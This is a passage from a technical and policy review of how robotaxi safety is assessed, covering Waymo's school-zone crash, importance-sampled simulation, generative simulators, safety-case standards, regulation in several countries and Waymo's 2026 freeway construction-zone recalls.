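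Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 mph and claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph came from the company's older driver model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Waymo's post does not include the analysis, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what the claim depends on. For steady braking,

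(impact speed)² = (approach speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

In the NIEON model, the human driver brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared. At that rate, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.0 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.1 metres. If Waymo's car and the modelled human braked equally hard, the car began braking 1.9 metres earlier, which at 17 mph is a quarter of a second. A modelled human who responded a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 11.5 mph rather than 14. Waymo's claim that its car reacted faster than a person is plausible, since software can respond very quickly, but the 14 mph figure is sensitive to small errors in the assumed response time.

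If Waymo applied the model as Scanlon and colleagues describe, it also took the approach speed of 17 mph as given. NHTSA (2026) questioned that speed when it opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

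Driving two miles per hour slower would probably have made a large difference. In the formula, slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the reduction of 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. If Waymo's car had been travelling at 15 mph when it began to brake at the same place, and had braked just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her.

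In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was well below the limit, and plenty of human drivers would have been going faster. But under British law, a careful and competent driver is supposed to anticipate hazards, and children running into the road outside a school are an obvious one. Understanding AI considers it unclear whether the car should have been more cautious. There was still no official answer in June 2026, when both the NTSB and NHTSA were investigating the crash, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March, gives no probable cause.

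Waymo has since introduced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver, which it says can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict (Waymo, 2026). If so, the model could be used to estimate how fast such a driver would have passed the school, but the announcement doesn't apply it to the Santa Monica crash. Waymo published the research with Delft University of Technology in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo, which also paid the university for part of the work, according to the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025). Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check how the model behaves.

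### Making dangerous events more frequent

Staged scenes and reconstructions test whether a car can handle a given danger, but they don't provide a crash rate. Simulating ordinary traffic would provide one, though almost all the computing would go to uneventful driving. Importance sampling reduces this waste by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting the crash rate for the change.

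As an invented example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the software crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is then two crashes per million encounters. A tester raises the share of dangerous cut-ins to one half and gives each crash a weight *w*:

*w* = natural probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

| | Ordinary simulation | With importance sampling |
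|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous cut-ins | 100 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 2 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per million encounters | 2 | 2 |

Both methods give the same result on average, but an estimate based on two crashes is little better than a guess, while one based on 100 crashes has a margin of error of about 20%. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million encounters to produce 100 crashes.

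Real traffic is much harder because a crash may depend on the movements of many vehicles over many seconds. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time and occasionally make a dangerous move. The group extended this work in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, Nature), training a neural network to choose when to make a dangerous move and which one to make. Nearly all moments in traffic are harmless and contain nothing the network could learn about crashes, so the group removed them from its training, which in one experiment eliminated 99.3% of the time steps.

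Feng and colleagues then tested a simulated driving model on a two-lane highway in runs of 400 metres. To estimate its crash rate to within 30%, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs and the new method needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. The model crashed in about three of every 1,000 runs with the new method. After weighting, the estimate matched, within the experiment's precision, the ordinary simulation's rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs. The researchers also took a real car with open-source driving software onto two test tracks, where it had to react to simulated traffic.

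They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the results of ordinary simulation, though not necessarily the crash rate on real roads. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the tester assumes, the natural probability in the invented example should be 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. Every weight is then half what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate. Omitting a danger altogether can cause a larger error. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in one of every 100,000 encounters and the software crashes half the time. Mattresses would cause five crashes per million encounters, more than twice as many as the cut-ins. A simulator without mattresses would still report two per million, and running it for longer would make that figure look more precise without correcting it.

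Later work has applied the idea to complete driving software. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated test runs of the planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The planner was given perfect information about its surroundings, and it crashed an estimated once every 240 miles, about 2,200 times the human rate used for comparison. That human rate is close to RAND's rate for reported crashes, so it probably leaves out minor contacts that a simulator would record, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A test like this can expose a bad planner with few resources, but certifying a good one is harder because the remaining crashes may come from events that the simulator lacks.

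*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent body run such tests before a company deploys cars widely. A car would take something like a driving-licence test in set scenes, then an accelerated test in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. The tester would not need to know how the software works. The second test would also count crashes between other vehicles, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out even when a Waymo car provoked them. A companion paper tries the method on open-source software, so how a commercial robotaxi would score is still unknown. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to select test cases from a very large study of human driving so that the set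 resembles real traffic and still covers the high-risk extremes.

### Generated worlds

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates its scenes with AI. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge collection of videos and produces interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce simulated readings from Waymo's lidar sensors as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or change what the car does and let the scene continue. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected.

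Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The company says the model lets it explore situations its fleet has never met, prepares the software for them in advance and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. The first claim is easy to accept, because testers can't stage events such as tornadoes on real roads.

The announcement gives no measurements of accuracy. It doesn't compare generated lidar readings with real ones from the same scene, or the behaviour of generated road users with that of real people. A generated elephant could look convincing to a person but reflect the simulated laser beams wrongly, and the software would then practise on readings that a real elephant wouldn't produce. The announcement also doesn't show that software that fails in generated scenes fails on the road, or that software that passes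 them is safer. Waymo says that long simulations are harder to keep stable, and that a more efficient version of the model helps. The generated scenes come with no estimate of how often each would occur on real roads, so engineers can't weight the failures to calculate a crash rate.

One of the examples is a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. The incident that led to Waymo's flood recall happened about two months later, and the recall concerned faster roads. Waymo doesn't say whether it tested its driving software in the generated flood. Even if it did, a test in a cul-de-sac might not have revealed a fault that appears at higher speeds. Generating a flood is useful only if someone also varies the road, the speed and the depth of the water.

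### How to check a simulator

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scene in reality. Waymo compares what its car did in track trials with what the simulator predicted. Scanlon and colleagues describe similar checks on simulated sensors, including their noise and range. They also assumed long processing delays so that the simulated car wouldn't react unrealistically fast. But engineers can compare simulation with reality only for scenes they can safely stage, which excludes a fatal crash at 45 mph.

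The road-works benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues is a useful independent case because it uses no company's data and they describe how they checked it. They located each dashcam by matching its video to Google Street View images, then placed the reconstructed scene on a public map. To check the result, they replayed the human drivers' routes in the simulator. All the drivers had got through the road works without incident, so their routes should score highly. If a replayed car leaves the road or hits something, the reconstruction or the map is probably wrong.

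Of 4,244 reconstructed scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 out of 100 and became the benchmark for planners. Filtering by score needs no manual checking, but it may discard good scenes along with bad ones. When Ghosh and colleagues replayed human driving from an established set of difficult scenes, recorded by properly equipped cars, it scored 85, below the threshold of 90. Some of the rejected road works may therefore have been accurate reconstructions of places where the human driver did something unusual but correct. The benchmark also gives planners perfect information about cones and barriers, so it can't test whether a car detects them.

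Their results also depend heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves. One learned planner collided in 51.8% of scenes when the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and in 39.1% when they could react. The collision rate of the best planner, the hybrid, fell from 4.7% to 1.6%. Anyone reading a simulated collision rate therefore needs to know which kind of traffic produced it and whether real drivers behave that way.

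A harder test of a simulator would be to use it to predict a fleet's crash rate in a new city, publish the prediction, and compare it with the actual rate a year later. A fleet of Waymo's size would produce enough data to check the prediction for injury crashes but not for deaths, so the simulator would remain unproven on the outcome for which people need it most.

### Events that nobody thinks to generate

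Every method in this section tests only what a person or a model has put into it. Searches like Feng and colleagues' have an advantage over a list of scenes because they can find dangerous combinations of movements that no engineer imagined, but they combine only what the simulator already contains, such as cars, lanes and manoeuvres. Generative models can draw on much more material, learned from videos, but someone still has to ask for an unusual object such as an elephant.

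Some of the failures in section 4 arose outside the scene around the car. A single simulated car at a dark traffic light would probably have passed the test, because it would have requested help and received an answer. The trouble in San Francisco began when hundreds of cars requested help at once, so a test could have found it only by including the whole fleet and the remote staff. Tests also need to include mistakes by remote staff, such as the Michigan agent's answer of "No" about the school bus, because a simulation that assumes correct answers can't show what the car does after a wrong one.

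Developers can reply that they add each new surprise to the library, so the gaps shrink. Kusano and colleagues claim that Waymo's library converges on a representative set of conflicts for a given operational design domain. Outsiders could test this claim with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. If the cars have logged 10,000 surprising events, and 50 of those were each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts events into kinds, and it becomes outdated when the cars move to a new city or the city changes around them.

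## Building and judging a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that the combined evidence for a car's safety is good enough for it to carry passengers. This argument has to be made before the car carries anyone, because road records, track trials and simulations each leave out part of what the car may meet.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case splits one large claim, such as "this taxi service is acceptably safe in Phoenix", into smaller claims that people can check. It supports the smallest claims with evidence, such as test logs and crash counts, and with an argument for why that evidence supports them. For example, 500 simulated approaches to a school bus support a claim about real buses only if the simulated buses look real to the car's sensors, so the argument must include reasons to believe they do.

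A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. For example, the engineers may have modelled only one make of bus. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), developers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Many engineers draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A tidy tree can still contain weak evidence. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

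### A case for stopping at a school bus

For example, the claim "the car remains stopped for a school bus with active signals" needs definitions before anyone can test it. "Active" might mean flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The safety case also has to name the roads it covers, because many states exempt oncoming traffic on a divided highway. The claim then splits into four smaller ones.

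| The car | Evidence | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| detects the bus and its signals in time | detection results on recorded buses | the recordings include few buses in fog or low sun | separate results for each condition, and no driving where examples are too few |
| decides to stop | track trials and simulation | another feature overrides the stop, as in Waymo's August 2025 release | tests of the whole system, with every feature switched on |
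| stays until the signals end | simulated waits while other cars pass the bus | a remote agent wrongly answers that the signals are off | tests with deliberately wrong answers, and a rule that a detected stop arm outweighs the agent |
| keeps doing so in service | counts of citations | nobody notices some violations | a search of the cars' own recordings |

In July 2025 Waymo could have filled in the first two columns truthfully, and its safety case would still have failed a month later. A written defeater about overriding features would have given engineers a reason to run the right test, but somebody would have had to think of it first.

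The claim as worded allows no exceptions, which no finite number of tests can establish. A practical case would claim a low rate of violations. Suppose, as in section 4, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure). A fleet driving four million miles a week would meet 400 a week, or 14,400 in a school year of 36 weeks. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below one violation a year takes about 43,000 encounters without a violation. Three hundred track runs without a violation would show only that the rate is below 1%, which allows up to 144 violations a year. A simulator can produce 43,000 runs quickly, but then the case depends on the simulator's accuracy.

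### What each standard covers

Five documents divide up the ways in which the car could fail at the bus.

| Document | What it covers | Example at the school bus |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | the brake controller fails |
| ISO 21448 | harm when nothing has malfunctioned | low sun hides the flashing lights from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components and the data behind them | the training data contains few buses with two stop arms |
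| ISO/TS 5083 | the automated driving system as a whole, at levels 3 and 4 | a sensor fails and no driver is there to take over |
| UL 4600 | the safety case | the case leaves out mistakes by remote staff |

ISO 26262 is the foundational standard and requires engineers to set safety requirements, design and write software to meet them, then test each stage of the design. ISO 21448 also covers the limits of perception and decision-making, which matter more once software does the driving. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the same cycle to AI, with requirements for training data, test data and monitoring in service. ISO/TS 5083 combines these standards for cars without a human fallback. UL 4600 lists the minimum topics a safety case must address but leaves its format to the developer.

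The boundaries between the standards are not always clear. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses to get out of their way, no part had broken. If the specification required the car to stay put, the behaviour was a software fault and belonged under ISO 26262. If the specification never settled which feature had priority, the gap belonged under ISO 21448. A developer who divides hazards between teams by standard needs to check that neither team assumes the other has dealt with a hazard.

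The standards also differ over when to write the case. Loba and colleagues describe a common reading of ISO 26262 in which the case is finished just before release, though the standard allows earlier work to be revisited. UL 4600 can be read as making the case the basis for developing the product. The order matters because engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around what they already have. Loba and colleagues link this bias to severe incidents in aviation and other fields. They would develop the argument and the car together from the start, which seems right, because an engineer who writes down the defeater about overriding features early in development still has time to commission the test.

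### Why engineers can't trace a requirement into a network

Conventional safety engineering depends on tracing. Engineers link each safety requirement to a part of the design, then to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In a hand-written planner, the requirement "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" might be linked to a dozen lines of code. A reviewer can read those lines, and if somebody changes them, engineers can use the links to find which tests to repeat.

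A neural network has no separate lines of code for the school-bus rule. It performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. No group of those numbers represents only that rule, because the same ones may also help the network recognise lorries and shop signs. Engineers normally check how much of the code their tests have run, but in an ordinary network a single image runs nearly all of it. Retraining the network to detect cyclists better can change any of the numbers, so engineers have to repeat every test instead of a few.

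The requirement is also hard to write. Nobody can define a school bus in terms of pixels, so developers train a network to recognise one. They can trace the requirement to the training data and test results instead, but this link is weaker, because ten thousand labelled pictures of school buses are evidence only that engineers tried to teach the network. Tests are needed to establish how well it learned. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the driving-software company Wayve, consider it difficult to justify an end-to-end model by standards alone, because such systems lack validated standards.

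A hand-written check outside the network makes a few requirements traceable again. For example, engineers could write a rule that forbids the car to move while its list of objects includes an extended stop arm, and a reviewer could read that rule. But the rule would fail whenever the network left the stop arm off the list.

### How much confidence a case deserves

Even when a reviewer finds evidence for every claim, they still have to decide how confident to be in the main one. Suppose each of the four smaller claims about the school bus deserves 95% confidence, and the main claim needs all four. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the main claim is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If the doubts are connected, for instance because two claims depend on the same simulator, that confidence could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Real cases often contain more than a hundred claims, so small doubts about each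 can add up to serious doubt about the main claim.

**Assurance 2.0**, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires developers to look for reasons a claim is false. It also limits the steps in an argument to five types: making a vague claim concrete, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, splitting a claim into smaller ones, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Developers justify these steps with side claims. In the school-bus case, they would need a side claim that the four smaller claims cover every way the car could wrongly move off.

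The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is very demanding for a car on public roads, where a power cut can expose a weakness that years of driving did not. Chen and colleagues admit that the method still has trouble measuring confidence and managing remaining doubts. They add a set of templates for considering people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment at each phase of the work. Developers using these could discover, for example, that nobody had considered the remote staff.

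Other methods put numbers on the whole tree. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how long three of them take for a case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. The estimates are 14 hours for Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities; 26 hours for Dempster–Shafer theory, which treats a verdict and the confidence behind it separately; and 13 hours for Certus, in which reviewers choose verbal levels of belief.

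Diemert and Weber, who also developed Certus, calculated these figures with a model rather than by timing people at work. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about the argument. With 132 pieces of evidence, judging the evidence takes up 11 of Certus's 13 hours and 22 of the 26 hours for Dempster–Shafer, which needs two judgements per piece. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that a manager signed a document, but nobody could assess Waymo's crash benchmark in that time.

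The comparison also does not show whether any method gives the right answer. To test that, someone would have to collect many claims that reviewers had rated at 95% and check whether about 95% of them were true. Until someone does, a percentage at the top of a safety case is more useful for finding where reviewers disagree than for deciding whether to release a car.

In **CUBICS**, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) address a narrower problem, which is that an average can hide a dangerous condition. Their method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate and measure of uncertainty for each. They tried it on a research model that detects objects in driving images. The model found 16,101 of 24,650 people (65%) overall, but 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

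Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate in that fog at 25%, after a small adjustment for scarce data, and treat the fog mainly as a situation that needs more testing. But 22 people are enough to suggest a real weakness, because the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall rate. This assumes that the 22 results are independent. If several of the people appeared in the same image, the interval should be wider. A car also takes many images as it approaches somebody, so a 65% detection rate per image doesn't mean that it would miss a third of pedestrians.

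In the school-bus case, engineers should therefore report detection results by weather, light and road layout. Three types of weather, three of light and four of road make 36 situations, and 300 failure-free tests in each would take 10,800 runs. Engineers can use CUBICS to find which situations lack data, but only among those they chose to distinguish. So far Herd and colleagues have tested it on single components but not on a complete driving system.

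**RAISE** offers safety case templates for cars that follow spoken or written instructions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that such a car must reject dangerous instructions and accept safe ones. The safety case needs both claims because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The templates divide each claim by manoeuvre, such as overtaking, reversing or changing lanes. Yu and colleagues applied them to one research model, SimLingo, in the CARLA simulator. This produced a structure for the argument but did not measure how often SimLingo correctly refuses instructions.

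Under RAISE, the developer would need evidence that the car refuses if a passenger who is late for work tells it to go round a school bus. The same reasoning could apply to instructions from remote staff. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote agent wrongly answered "No", which had the effect of a dangerous instruction, and the car accepted the answer.

### Waymo's published method and its audit

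In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo describe how the company builds its safety case. They sort hazards by whether they come from the car's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. The case covers the whole taxi service, including dispatch and remote assistance.

For each test method, Waymo claims both that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car has reached it. A critic can therefore accept the results of Waymo's collision tests and still object that the NIEON model, which sets their pass mark, is too lenient.

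Waymo sets out these arguments in tables with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. It added the last two in response to Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher who argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support and overlooking problems. The columns help, but the counter-argument column is for alternatives that Waymo has rejected, along with its reasons. An objection that Waymo can't answer would have to go under limitations, where it might look less serious.

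Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can study the blank table but not the completed one, whose evidence column links to internal documents. Waymo (2025) later announced twelve criteria for approving a new deployment and described who makes the decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets these out. Outsiders again get the company's method, but not its safety case for any particular city or software release.

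Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety-case programme. Over several months, the auditors interviewed staff and reviewed how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process. They found that the programme followed the guidance of AVSC, an industry consortium, and met ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. They also spent several days observing remote assistance and confirmed that it followed AVSC's best practice.

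The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its procedures, but much weaker evidence that the claims in the safety case are true, because Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any independent tests of the car or recalculation of its results. An audit of training and procedures would not necessarily reveal weaknesses like the two that appeared in the following weeks. In December, a power cut produced more requests than the audited remote-assistance programme could handle, and in January one of the programme's agents gave the wrong answer about the school bus.

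### Developers who grade their own case

At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop the test methods write the safety case, the owners of those methods check it, and another reviewer looks for bias. But all of these people work for the company. Favarò and colleagues defend the arrangement as a balance between accuracy, efficiency and expertise. Insiders know the system best, and an outsider might miss a technical flaw that an insider would find.

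Independence matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and delay is expensive. An employee who doubts a simulator's accuracy may have to hold up a launch that colleagues have spent a year preparing. Even honest people can bias the result if they question bad news harder than good news. Waymo recognises this problem in its software, and built a separate AI "Critic" to look for bad driving because the driving software would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". The Critic is separate from the driving software but not independent of Waymo.

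The threat of lawsuits gives companies some reason to argue carefully that their systems are safe. Loba and colleagues expect courts to scrutinise the safety argument after a serious crash, so a careless one could cost the company a lot of money. But that scrutiny comes after somebody has been hurt. It would be better to give outside assessors access to the raw evidence, let them choose some of the tests, and require the company to publish any objections it had not resolved. Companies could still keep their source code and maps confidential.

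### Who must be convinced

The value of an outside assessor also depends on whether anyone can stop the launch. The answer in late 2026 varies by country.

| Place | Who decides before a driverless service starts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | the manufacturer | whether the vehicle meets federal standards, which do not test how an automated system drives |
| California | state regulators | whether to grant permits |
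| UN and EU type approval | a government approval authority | whether the risk is reasonable |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | the government | whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
| China | city and national authorities | whether to admit vehicles under local rules and pilot schemes |

American federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve driving systems in advance, but it can investigate them afterwards and seek a recall, as it did over the school buses. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The administration has also proposed dropping the existing requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing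 Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would bring safety cases into federal law, but only for commercial vehicles such as trucks. A House committee advanced it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, as Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the case would have to include a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity plan, and evidence that the truck recognises school buses and can bring itself to a safe stop. Manufacturers would still certify for themselves that their trucks met the standard.

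The SELF DRIVE Act, a broader bill, was introduced in February. In March, OOIDA, an association of small trucking businesses, told Congress that the bill would let driverless trucks onto public roads without independent safety verification, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026). The objection is fair, even though OOIDA's members could lose jobs to such trucks.

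**California** requires permits for testing and for commercial service, and issued new rules in April 2026. Its regulators can also restrict an existing service, as they did in November when they barred Waymo from freeways. The SELF DRIVE Act could weaken this power. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the bill would forbid states to "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems. Lawyers would probably disagree about whether a freeway ban counts as such a prohibition. If it does, the Act would remove one of the country's few outside checks before any federal approval replaced it.

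**The UN and EU rules** use type approval, which means a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Loba and colleagues note that international regulation requires a safety argument for this approval. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, with EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU rule ties its criteria to the vehicle's operational design domain. But neither makes clear how a manufacturer should deal with concerns beyond overall accident statistics, such as a risk that falls mostly on children.

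Britain's Act also requires government authorisation. The planned minimum standard is a careful and competent driver, but the full scheme is not yet in operation. The Act makes it a crime for an authorised company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it should have provided. This partly addresses the problem of companies grading themselves, because a company that hid a bad result could be prosecuted, though it could still be too optimistic about its evidence.

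**China** relies heavily on local permission. Beijing has had its own regulation for automated vehicles since April 2025, and in 2023 national ministries began a pilot scheme for admitting such vehicles to the roads. Officials can demand evidence before a service expands, but without published crash data, people outside the government can't judge how good that evidence is.

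## Whether the evidence survives updates and new territory

When a regulator approves a driverless service, the safety record it relies on covers one software version, on one vehicle with one set of sensors, within one operational design domain. Within months, the company may change the software, the vehicle or the city. After any of these changes, the old record is evidence about a similar system, and somebody has to show that the two systems are similar enough.

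### What a change does to an old record

An update usually leaves most of the driving unchanged, so miles driven before it still provide some evidence of safety. But even a small chance of a serious new fault can noticeably raise the expected crash rate. Suppose a company is 95% confident that its new release is as safe as the last one, but sees a 5% chance of a fault that makes crashes ten times as frequent (these figures are invented). The expected crash rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the old one.

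New driving data can quickly rule out a tenfold rise in common crashes. At four million miles a week and its published rate, Waymo's fleet would have about three injury crashes a week, and a tenfold rise would make that 27. Ruling out a tenfold rise in deaths takes longer. If the old version had one death per 100 million miles, ruling out a rate of one per 10 million would take 30 million miles without a death, or seven to eight weeks of driving. The software release that drove past stopped school buses was in wide use for only about that long. A fault confined to stopped school buses would also barely change the overall crash rate.

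A new city raises the same problem, and a new type of road can make it worse. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes was not evidence about freeways. Freeways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, but a car that can stop within 6 metres from 20 miles per hour needs about 60 metres from 65 miles per hour.

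If a new car has different cameras and lidars, its network receives different readings from the same row of cones, so engineers have to repeat their perception tests on that car. Tests of the planner carry over better, provided that the new car's list of detected objects is as accurate as the old one's.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with freeway road works shows how hard it is to keep evidence up to date, because the fleet and its territory kept changing while the company tried to fix the fault. Waymo described the first events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about them. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures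 including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone on a ride that month, despite signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, the only ones that could then drive on freeways without a human driver. According to NHTSA's form, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The first fault can lead a car to enter a closure it has recognised, so fixing it requires changing the planner's priorities. The second requires better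 perception. The wording doesn't show which fault was more common, and the form's separate field for the cause is blank.

In the 17 June version of the form on NHTSA's website, Waymo promised software improvements only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July gives more detail. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority, slows the car when it may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

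Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) dates the return to July, and Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The dates are compatible if the cars first returned without paying passengers or in only a few places, but none of these sources explains the difference.

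Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, and then the incidents began again. The next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The count probably includes the three cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow down all the lanes behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

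The same day, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

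| Correction | Next known incidents |
|---|---|
| from 20 April: freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures | seven cars on 18 May |
| 16–29 June: software update | eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: change to reduce exposure to closed lanes | three cars on 9 November |
| 10–11 November: no driverless freeway trips | none reported, as the cars stay off freeways |

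Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each covers 4,488 vehicles and includes both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo still had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem at the end of November.

The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* traces it to a collision in May. A Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer's signal but did not keep obeying it once passing vehicles hid the officer. When the junction ahead emptied, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November, about six months after the collision.

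### How many encounters a fix must survive

Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that the cars now enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closures they meet. By the 3/*n* rule from section 6, they would need about 30,000 encounters without an entry. If a car entered one closure, they would need about 47,000 encounters. One in 10,000 isn't a very strict target, because a fleet that met 500 closures a day (an invented figure) would still enter about 18 a year at that rate.

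Engineers need to define an encounter before counting. One reasonable definition is a single approach by one car to an active closure it could drive into. A looser definition inflates the count. If a company also counted cars that passed a closure from three lanes away, and these easy cases made up nine in ten encounters, only 3,000 of 30,000 encounters would be real tests. A clean record on those 3,000 would show only that the failure rate was below one in 1,000.

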